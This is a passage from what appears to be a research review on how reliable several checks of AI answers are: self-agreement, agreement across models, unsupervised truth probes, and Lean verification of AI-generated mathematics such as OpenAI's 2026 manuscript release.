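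The entropy is also 0 if all ten answers name the same wrong city, so the method can detect only errors that vary from one run to the next. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, Bradley (2024) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o nine multiple-choice questions about short passages without showing it the passages. He asked each question 1,200 times, with the options in random order. On three of the nine, the model chose the same wrong answer more than 99 per cent of the time. Koriat's students also tended to repeat popular wrong answers, but much less reliably.

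### How often repeated answers are wrong

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, measured how well the confidence score works, using coursework from a graduate computer science class. The 53 participants asked a model each of their questions 50 times, producing 265,000 answers. Some questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options. The others came from AIME, an American mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. The class used three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, from April 2025. Ding calls the largest the frontier model, although OpenAI has since released much stronger ones.

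Ding compared the share of matching answers with whether the most common answer was right. The rank correlation was positive in all twelve comparisons, but it was only 0.20 to 0.59. The table gives results for GPQA, and its last column is approximate because it is calculated from the others.

| Model | Right overall | Cases with at least 80% agreement | Wrong among those | Wrong among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
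| GPT-4.1 nano | 40% | 50% | 50% | 70% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 52% | 62% | 36% | 68% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, told to reason step by step | 58% | 59% | 28% | 62% |
| GPT-4.1, full size | 48% | 77% | 48% | 65% |

The full-size model gave the most consistent answers but was no more accurate than mini. Someone who accepted its answer to a question whenever at least 80 per cent of its attempts agreed would have accepted answers to 77 per cent of the questions, and almost half of those answers would have been wrong. Ding suggests that training after the initial stage may concentrate a model's probability on one answer without making that answer more likely to be right, but did not test this.

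The participants wrote their own prompts and did not record the exact version of each model, so Ding repeated the comparison on 48 questions with fixed versions. The full-size model again agreed with itself more than mini did, though both were equally accurate. The 48 per cent figure applies to hard questions, which the full-size model answered without step-by-step reasoning and mostly got wrong. On easier questions, high agreement would be a much better sign that an answer is right.

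A smaller check on newer models from Anthropic gave a similar result. Claude Opus 4.7's answers reached 80 per cent agreement on 88 per cent of the 48 questions, and 36 per cent of those high-agreement answers were wrong. For the mid-sized Claude Sonnet 4.6, only 20 per cent were wrong. Ding drew ten answers per question, so the exact figures are uncertain.

Some of the agreement on GPQA came from the models favouring some option letters over others. Both mini and the full-size model chose "D" only about 15 per cent of the time, even after Ding shuffled the options. Mini's most common answer had the same content in the original order and in two shuffled orders on only 35 per cent of questions, and the full-size model's did on 56 per cent. An engineer can remove this false agreement by shuffling the options between runs and comparing the content of the answers instead of their letters.

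Agreement is more useful for saving money than for deciding what to believe. When Ding simulated stopping the runs as soon as the answers clearly agreed, the models needed 60 per cent fewer runs on average, without making more errors.

### What a 60 per cent figure means

In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) tested more recent models, GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 800 questions about finance. Three of their four question sets are multiple-choice and come from professional exams. The fourth, FinQA, requires calculations from financial tables. They usually compared the answer to the original question with the answers to three altered versions, rather than repeating the question word for word. The ten kinds of alteration included reordering the options, translating the question and adding irrelevant facts. They collected 23,170 sets of answers. They scored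 agreement as 1 minus the ratio of the answers' entropy to its highest possible value, so identical answers score 1 and entirely different answers score 0.

| Agreement score | Right | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or higher | 19,579 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Below 0.8 | 1,577 | 801 | 33.7% |

Sixty per cent of the wrong answers (1,213 of 2,014) had high agreement, compared with almost 90 per cent of all answers, so high-agreement answers were less likely to be wrong than the others. Accepting only high-agreement answers would have cut the error rate from 8.7 to 5.8 per cent, but most of the errors would have been among the accepted answers, which nobody checks.

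Zhang and colleagues also report that in 77.7 per cent of the 1,213 cases, the model gave the same wrong answer to every version. They take this as evidence that the errors are stable preferences and not noise, but the figure probably reflects the scoring rule more than it reflects stable preferences. If three of four answers match, the score is only 0.59, so a multiple-choice answer can reach 0.8 only if all four match. The 77.7 per cent is 942 cases, which is exactly the number of high-agreement errors in the three multiple-choice sets. The remaining 271 matches the number from FinQA, where a model can write the same amount in different ways.

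Raising the threshold from 0.6 to 1 hardly changed the results because, under the scoring rule, no multiple-choice answer with four versions can score between those two values. The 60 per cent figure doesn't have this problem, but it rests on fewer independent cases than it seems to. Each question appears about 29 times on average, so a few dozen misleading questions could account for many of the errors.

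Zhang and colleagues recommend checking a small sample of questions with known answers before relying on agreement in a new field. These are in effect seed questions, and a few would be enough to expose a problem as large as the one Ding found. If 48 per cent of high-agreement answers are wrong, ten such answers will almost certainly include at least one error.

Asking a model to review its own work also relies on agreement. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, had ten models produce something with a given property and then judge whether it had that property. For example, a model rewrote a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became correct, and then answered it. The models that agreed with themselves more often also repeated more medical mistakes from a set confirmed by physicians. Ten models are too few to show that this holds generally, but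 the result doesn't support choosing a medical model because it agrees with itself.

### When different models make the same mistake

Asking several different models seems safer, because one model's quirks should not affect the others. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using two public collections of multiple-choice results. They compared pairs of models only on questions that both got wrong, because two accurate models will often agree simply by being right.

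| Collection | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected if models picked wrong answers at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models shared more errors when they came from the same company or had the same basic design. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. On Helm, Kim and colleagues' statistical model implies that two models from different companies choose the same wrong answer about 74 per cent of the time if each is one standard deviation more accurate than average, and about 52 per cent of the time if each is one standard deviation less accurate.

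Their analysis doesn't show why, but they point to research suggesting that different models come to represent information in similar ways. Another possible reason is that weak models miss many questions by guessing, which spreads their wrong answers over all the options, while strong models mainly miss questions that have an especially tempting wrong option or an error in the answer key.

Bradley found seven questions, out of more than 12,000 in a test called MMLU-Pro, on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same answer and the answer key marked it wrong. Six of the seven had a mistaken key or more than one correct option. Such near-unanimous agreement against the key can therefore be a good reason to check it. Faulty keys don't explain shared errors in general, because most questions had a correct key and Bradley found that all the models shared errors more often than chance would predict.

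Shared errors also distort the results when one model marks another's work. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for marking the others. Each model used this way overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because it counted shared mistakes as correct. It also understated the accuracy of stronger models, because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had missed.

Suppose three models answer yes-or-no questions, and each is right 80 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6 per cent of the time. If instead one question in ten misleads all three models, and their errors on the other questions are independent, each model must be wrong on 11.1 per cent of those other questions to remain 80 per cent accurate overall.

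| | Independent errors | One question in ten misleads all three |
|---|---|---|
| One model is right | 80% | 80% |
| The majority is right | 89.6% | 86.9% |
| All three agree | 52% | 73% |
| They are right when all three agree | 98.5% | 86.2% |

When models share errors, the majority is only slightly less accurate, but unanimous answers are wrong about nine times as often. Unanimous answers are also more common, so the vote looks more reassuring even though it is less reliable. Adding more models of the same kind could raise the majority's accuracy to 90 per cent at most, because they would all get the misleading tenth of questions wrong. The methods that estimate medical tests' error rates from disagreements between the tests would also miss these errors, since the models never disagree about them.

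Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to predict from models' writing which pairs would fail together. They collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much two models' texts have in common by compressing them. If C(x) is the size of text *x* after compression and C(xy) the size of both texts compressed together, then:

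distance = (C(xy) − the smaller of C(x) and C(y)) ÷ the larger of C(x) and C(y)

Suppose one text compresses to 100 units, the other to 120, and the two together to 150. The distance between them is (150 − 100) ÷ 120 = 0.42. If the texts had nothing in common, the two together would take 220 units and the distance would be 1. Tieman and Markou then scrambled the characters in the texts and removed the part of the distance that they could predict from the scrambled versions, since that part reflects only how often each character occurs.

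Pairs of models that were further apart on this measure tended to share fewer errors. The average rank correlation across ten separate tests was −0.22 (95 per cent interval −0.31 to −0.12), after allowing for the models' accuracy and for how similar their answers were in meaning. The correlation was negative on all ten tests, so it is probably real, but it accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in rank. Even the fifth of pairs that were furthest apart shared more errors than expected by chance.

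Tieman and Markou also counted a match as expected if other models often chose the same wrong answer. This makes sense for finding pairs of models that are unusually alike. But a vote can also go wrong when nearly every model tends to choose the same wrong option, and choosing models by this distance would do little to prevent that.

### Looking for truth inside a model

Other researchers look for signs inside a model of whether it represents a claim as true. *Contrast-consistent search*, which Collin Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, does this without using any right answers. They wrote each claim in two versions, such as "Is Canberra the capital of Australia? Yes" and the same question followed by "No". They recorded the model's internal activity for both, and subtracted the average for all "Yes" versions and all "No" versions so that the added word itself would not give the difference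 away. Then they trained a *probe*, a simple formula that turns this activity into a probability that the version is true. If the probe gives the two versions probabilities *p* and *q*, training minimises:

loss = (p + q − 1)² + (the smaller of p and q)²

The squared sum penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1, and the last term penalises indecision. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. The loss is the same if the probe swaps the two probabilities, so someone still has to work out whether a high value means "true" or "false".

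Farquhar and colleagues showed in 2023 that this method can find features that have nothing to do with truth. Suppose each prompt gives Alice's opinion of the claim. If Alice thinks the claim is true, the "Yes" version agrees with her and the "No" version does not. A probe that detects agreement with Alice can then give probabilities of 1 and 0, which pass the consistency check and achieve a perfect loss whether or not Alice is right. In their experiments, the method often found a feature like this instead of the truth.

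### Labels that predict one another

*Internal coherence maximisation* adds a stronger requirement. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, looked for a set of true-or-false labels in which the model could predict each label from all the others. They scored a set of labels by:

score = α × Σ log P(label i, given all the other labels) − number of contradictions

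The number α sets how much predictability counts. Simple rules about contradictions, such as that two different answers to the same sum can't both be right, rule out some absurd solutions. One such solution is labelling every claim "true", which would make the labels very easy to predict.

Logical consistency alone usually allows several ways to label a set of claims. For example, a set might contain the claims "lying is more harmless than honesty" and "writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on the tests", together with the reverse of each. Labelling the claims that favour honesty and correct code "true" and the others "false" is consistent, but so is the opposite labelling. The model was trained on enough text about harm to predict the first set of labels better, so that set gets the higher score.

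There are far too many possible sets to try them all. The procedure therefore searches step by step:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, usually eight.
2. Pick another example and let the model label it, using the labels so far as a guide.
3. If the new label contradicts an earlier one, choose the consistent pair of labels with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if it raises the total score. If it lowers the score, keep it only with a probability that shrinks with the size of the drop and as the search goes on.
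5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, sometimes returning to examples that already have labels.

Wen and colleagues then trained the model on its own labels and compared it with copies trained on other labels. They used versions of Meta's Llama 3 models that had not been trained as assistants. The task in the last row is to guess which of two blog posts a man wrote.

| Task | Standard labels | Labels from GPT-4o | Contrast-consistent search | Internal coherence maximisation |
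|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school maths problems | 78.1% | 75.1% | 67.0% | 77.0% |
| Recognising common misconceptions | 92.0% | 81.9% | 63.0% | 90.9% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless answer | 65.5% | 65.2% | 53.0% | 68.0% |
| Guessing an author's gender | 80.5% | 77.0% | not reported | 79.7% |

In three of the four rows, the standard labels are the test's own right answers, and the method came within about a percentage point of them. For helpfulness, each standard label is one person's judgement, and the method did slightly better. That comparison was easier because one person's judgement is noisy and the researchers scored the results against the majority of four people.

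Guessing an author's gender is the task closest to the method's intended use, where people can't supply good labels. Five people who tried it were right only 60 per cent of the time. The researchers could still score the model because the authors had stated their gender.

Wen and colleagues also used the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average it scored as well as one trained with Anthropic's human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and code. The scores came from another model that Anthropic trained to rate answers, so they are weaker evidence than a comparison with right answers.

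Wen and colleagues designed one test to make the method fail. They decided that the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun, but told the model only to pick the better poem. The method did no better than chance, because the model did not associate mentioning the sun with being a good poem. The method can bring out only concepts that are already prominent in the model. They also could not rule out that some of the test questions were in Llama's original training data.

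### Why coherent labels might be accurate

In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) offer a theory of why such methods work. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the joint probability that the model gives them. A highly coherent set takes few bits to describe, so searching for coherence favors simple patterns over unrelated answers. They compare this search with reflective equilibrium.

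Choosing the most coherent set of answers gives the best chance of getting every answer right at once, but it can mean getting fewer right on average. In one example, 30 per cent of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, and nobody puts it on only one of them. The other 70 per cent divide equally among four combinations, such as mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries. The most coherent guess about a person is mayonnaise on both, which has a 30 per cent chance of being right on both foods, compared with 17.5 per cent for mustard and ketchup. But 35 per cent of people put mustard on burgers and 35 per cent put ketchup on fries, so guessing mustard and ketchup gets 0.7 answers right on average, compared with 0.6 for mayonnaise on both.

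Qiu and colleagues' main theorem covers cases where some right answers are known. It gives a minimum accuracy that is very likely to hold if the answers are coherent and fit the known ones. This minimum is highest when the model used to measure coherence is as close as possible to the process that produced the right answers. They warn that a method with the best guaranteed minimum may still do worse than others in typical cases, and they did not compare it with the alternatives. They offer only a conjecture, with an informal argument, about why maximising coherence works when no right answers are known.

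They also respond to the objection that a conspiracy theory can be coherent. They argue that a model trained on a vast amount of text will assign low probability to most false systems of belief, because these conflict with that text. This is plausible for fringe beliefs but less so for mistakes that most texts repeat. Wen and colleagues' result on common misconceptions is encouraging here, but someone had already identified and corrected those misconceptions, and the corrections may have been in the model's training data.

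In a small experiment, Qiu and colleagues repeatedly revised a small Llama model's answers to school maths problems to make them more coherent. Accuracy rose from 25 to 36 per cent after 40 rounds. Stopping each run at its best round would have given an average of 46 per cent, but finding that round requires knowing the right answers. Some of the text also became unnatural after many rounds, which they suggest may be a sign of pushing coherence too far.

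### Harder tests of label-free methods

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier tests were too easy because truth was usually the most prominent difference between the examples, about half the examples were true, and every question had a definite answer. They built datasets without these advantages and tried several methods on them, including contrast-consistent search and a method related to internal coherence maximisation that needs less computation.

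One dataset contained public statements that were accurate or inaccurate and leaned left or right, with no link between accuracy and leaning. Most methods sorted the statements by political leaning even when the prompt was about accuracy. In a second dataset, the task was to detect malicious computer commands after training on examples of which 99 or 100 per cent were safe. A third dataset mixed solutions to maths problems with political opinions. A good method would give high scores to right solutions, low scores to wrong ones and middle scores to opinions, which have no agreed answer.

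No method reliably did well on any of these three problems. Canavan and colleagues also trained probes on easy claims with known answers, such as which of two numbers is larger, hoping they would work on harder ones. These probes were no more reliable, and combining this training with the label-free methods helped only partly. The fully label-free probes were unreliable even though the researchers used the right answers to decide which end of each probe's scale meant "true". Someone working on questions that nobody can answer would have to make that choice without them.

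## Mathematical and research results claimed by AI systems

Mathematicians can sometimes confirm an answer that nobody knew before, which users of label-free methods cannot do. A valid proof settles a question, and a computer can check the proof. This became important on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results from an unreleased model. The collection holds 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, and came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems. Many of the manuscripts included a second version of the proof written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics.

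### What a Lean proof establishes

To use Lean, someone writes the definitions, the statement and every step of the proof as code. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from the definitions, the axioms and earlier steps. The kernel applies the same rules whether a professor or a language model wrote the proof, and no matter how confidently it was presented. If the kernel accepts a proof with no gaps and no added assumptions, the conclusion follows from the definitions and axioms.

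A proof assistant's kernel doesn't check whether the formal statement means what the paper's title claims. For example, it would accept a proof that every whole number greater than 5 and less than 5 is prime, because no such number exists. This mistake is obvious in a single line, but a reader could easily miss a similar one among hundreds of lines of definitions.

Lean's kernel also cannot check whether a result is new, because it has no record of earlier work on the problem. In October 2025 OpenAI researchers announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems from a list of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the model had only found published solutions that Thomas Bloom, who keeps the list, had missed. In August 2026 experts told Scientific American that two of the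 most exciting results in an OpenAI paper used ideas from recent publications without proper credit. Lean had checked the proofs of both results.

### What partial checking gave

Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's count, the main results of 300 of the 719 manuscripts, or about 42 per cent, were formalised in Lean. The Economist, quoted in The Week's *Mathspocalypse now* (2026), counted only 127 papers with Lean code, perhaps because several manuscripts can depend on one formal proof. OpenAI warned that some of the unformalised results could contain errors.

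Even for the 42 per cent, people had to check that the formal statements matched the original problems. Four days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) wrote in *On mass-produced math* that nobody had yet confirmed this.

Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because of a wrong sign. The mistake invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 more, in some cases to repair proofs. These 17 manuscripts are 2.4 per cent of the collection, but they include only problems found within about a day. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credited an internal audit with finding the problems. Nobody can calculate an error rate from the 17 without knowing how many errors that audit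 missed.

The number of failed attempts also affects how many published results are likely to be wrong. Suppose the model produced a wrong proof for each of the roughly 3,600 problems it didn't solve, and OpenAI's checks caught 99 per cent of them. About 36 of the 372 published families would still be wrong, or nearly one in ten. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland has asked OpenAI to publish the failures, which would help outsiders estimate this error rate. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that he expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

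Independent checking has been slow. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory, his own field. He thought only seven relevant and found only one with a Lean proof. In *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026), a mathematician writes that a colleague could not understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* (International Business Times) reports that the panel of mathematicians OpenAI consulted about the release has not endorsed the findings.

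The most famous claim came a month before the release. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million to anyone who settles whether a smooth flow must stay smooth. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof, with a Lean version, that a flow can develop a singularity, a point where its speed becomes infinite. Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?* explains that the proof addresses statements C and D of the institute's official wording, and that a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Proving either statement would settle the prize problem. A reader who saw only the headline might wrongly think OpenAI had shown that a singularity can form without an outside force.

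Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result, subject to further scrutiny. As of September, the Clay Institute had not accepted it. In October, Peter Woit of Columbia University was still asking in his blog post *Slopocalypse* whether anyone could trust the Lean verification, and in late November an Infobae article called the solution controversial. The formal proof is strong evidence that the argument is valid. Checking that the Lean statement means what it should is easier for this problem than for hundreds of others, because many specialists know the official wording and have a reason to compare the code with it.

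### A model that predicted what it could solve

A mathematician deciding which of 4,000 problems to give a model would like to know which ones it can solve. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the model itself could predict this. On 12 August 2026, the researchers asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, which studies shapes using calculus. The model had to choose conjectures that it estimated it had at least a 50 per cent chance of settling, and state the chance for each. It then worked on them until 1 September.

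Eight of the 100 problems were not open when the model stated its confidence. It had solved two itself while preparing the list, and other people had already published solutions to the other six. The model had wrongly described five of the eight as open. It then offered answers to 11 of the remaining 92, and Khaitan and colleagues accepted nine as genuine.

The other two answers solved the problems as written, but the researchers had misstated them. One problem concerned an equation in which a number *a* appears as an exponent. The conjecture, as written, was that for any *a* outside a certain range, only quadratic functions of a certain kind satisfy the equation. The model chose *a* = 0. Any positive quantity to the power 0 is 1, so every suitable function satisfied the equation, and the model only had to name one that wasn't quadratic. In the other problem, the researchers had left out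 a technical condition, which the model's counterexample did not meet.

Lean accepted both proofs. They are also the only two files that Khaitan and colleagues list as free of geometric assumptions. Lean's library still lacks much of the geometry that these conjectures use, so the formal proofs of the genuine solutions generally assume some known facts.

The researchers also dropped five problems without a clear, faithful statement, including these two, which left 87.

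| Stated chance of solving | Problems | Solved | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 | 5% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 | 5% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 | 18% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 | 38% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0 | 0% |

The model's average forecast was a 62 per cent chance of success, which implies about 54 solutions, but it found nine (10 per cent). Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 50 per cent would have received. The score was poor because the forecasts were badly calibrated and barely separated solvable problems from unsolvable ones. In Murphy's formula, applied to the rows of the table, miscalibration (the reliability term) adds about 0.27 to the score, while separating the problems (the resolution term) subtracts only about 0.01.

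Some of this overconfidence may come from how the model picked the problems. If its estimates are too high for some conjectures and too low for others, keeping only the conjectures it rates above 50 per cent will select mostly those it rated too high. Its estimates might be less inflated for conjectures someone else chose.

Khaitan and colleagues argue that the estimates are still useful for ranking problems. In about 71 per cent of pairs of one solved and one unsolved problem, counting ties as half, the model had given the solved one the higher chance of success. But one line of argument settled three of the nine solved problems and another settled two, so there were fewer than nine independent successes. When the researchers kept related problems together, the 95 per cent interval ran from 41 to 91 per cent, which includes the 50 per cent expected from random guessing. The model may also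 have put more effort into problems it had rated as more likely to be solved. A mathematician could reasonably use such estimates to decide which problems to try first, but not to judge how much success to expect.

### When the judge is another copy of the model

Before Khaitan and colleagues accepted an answer, a separate instance of the model checked its assumptions, calculations and scope. Lean then checked the formal proof. To check whether the formal statement matched the conjecture, one model translated the Lean code back into English, with instructions not to fix anything, and another compared the translation with the source. The team also included specialists in geometric analysis.

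A fresh instance of the model can catch a slip that the first one made by chance, because it is not committed to the argument. It is much less likely to catch a mistake that comes from a false assumption they share. Suppose a model produces 100 flawed proofs. A reviewer that misses one flaw in ten, independently of the author, lets 10 through. If half of the flaws come from false assumptions that the reviewer shares, and it misses all of those and one in ten of the rest, it lets 55 through. The tests of shared errors between language models suggest that even a model from another company would not be fully independent.

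Lean largely removes this danger for the proof itself, because its kernel checks proofs by fixed rules and doesn't share the model's errors. The model can therefore write both the proof and the Lean code without having to be trusted about either. Lean eventually confirmed all 11 answers, which is evidence that the reviewing instance is reliable if no answer it accepted was dropped along the way. Still, by the formula for unbroken records, 11 out of 11 is compatible with a reviewer whose approvals are right only 76 per cent of the time.

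The model that compared statements had no such backing. It caught two real mistakes in earlier drafts, one of them a missing condition, but in the end it approved all 13 files it was given, including the two that answered the wrong problem. It had presumably compared the code with the researchers' own wording, which already contained the mistake. The two catches also can't be used to estimate how many mistakes it missed.

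### Research that no proof checker can settle

Most research can't be checked by a computer program the way a formal proof can. For example, a machine learning paper may claim that a training method makes models more honest. A computer can confirm that the code runs, but that doesn't show that the experiment measured honesty.

One way to judge research by AI systems is to give AI agents questions whose answers researchers have found but not yet published, and ask those researchers to assess the results. In two such trials, the agents could write all the code and run every experiment, and the researchers could still reject both results.

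The agents can't look up the answers, as GPT-5 did with the Erdős problems, because the answers are unpublished. An examiner who checked only whether the experiments ran would pass work that the researchers rejected. But two cases would show little about how often agents fail. If agents produced acceptable work 78 per cent of the time, two failures in a row would happen about one time in twenty. The researchers know their questions better than anyone, but they may prefer their own approach, so it would help to add reviewers who don't know which work came from an agent.

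*First Proof*, a set of ten research problems from February 2026, applies the idea of seed questions, whose answers are already known to those asking, to research mathematics. *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 'Impossible' Math Problems* (Harvey, 2026) describes how eleven mathematicians took the problems from their own unpublished work. They already had the solutions, but someone still has to read each new proof, because it can be correct without resembling the original. *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026) acknowledges that correctness is hard to establish without expert review.

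For experimental work, the nearest equivalent is to give an agent a question that researchers have already answered, withhold the answer, and compare the agent's conclusion with theirs. This can show whether the agent reaches known conclusions, but an examiner would mark it wrong if it correctly disagreed with the published answer.

Researchers can replicate a result without knowing the right answer. If a second team reruns an agent's code and gets the same numbers, it has ruled out invented results but little else, because an error in the code, such as a wrong sign, produces the same wrong number every time. A team that writes its own code and collects its own data can catch far more errors, but it may still repeat a mistake in how the question was set up, such as a poor measure of honesty. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement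 that a single prompt to a single agent produced most of the results. Anyone can check the proofs, but outsiders can't test that statement because the model is unavailable.

Expert reviewers can notice that a measure is poor or a question uninteresting, but they also miss many errors. In a 2008 experiment, Sara Schroter and colleagues sent papers with nine major planted errors each to about 600 reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ*. On the first paper, the reviewers found an average of 2.6 errors, or 29 per cent. Three reviewers with that detection rate would together find about 64 per cent of the errors if they missed them independently, and fewer if some errors are hard for everyone to find.

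Planted errors can also be used to estimate the number of real ones. Suppose an examiner plants 20 errors in a batch of agents' papers, and a reviewer finds 12 of them along with 6 that nobody planted. If she found the same 60 per cent of the real errors, there were 10, and 4 remain. As with the false signals that physicists plant in their detectors, this assumes that the planted errors are about as hard to find as the real ones. A deleted condition or a flipped sign is easy to plant, but it is much harder to imitate an experiment that answers a slightly different question from the one in the paper's title, which may be the more common fault in an agent's work.

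The same test would fill the gap in Khaitan and colleagues' checks. They could remove one condition from each of 50 correct formal statements, mix these with 50 unaltered ones, and count how many of each the judging model flags. This would take little work and measure both sensitivity and specificity.

Success in mathematics is some reason to trust an AI system with other research. A model that can keep a hundred-page argument free of errors can probably also carry out a long statistical analysis correctly. But the published proofs are what remained after a filter removed the model's failures. OpenAI's model produced publishable results on about 9 per cent of its 4,000 problems, counting each family as one problem, and Lean could confirm many of them. If an agent had the same success rate in a field without such a filter, and wrote up every attempt equally confidently, about nine in ten of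 its papers would be wrong. Readers would have to rely on reviewers to find the good ones, and reviewers in Schroter's experiment missed most of the major errors.
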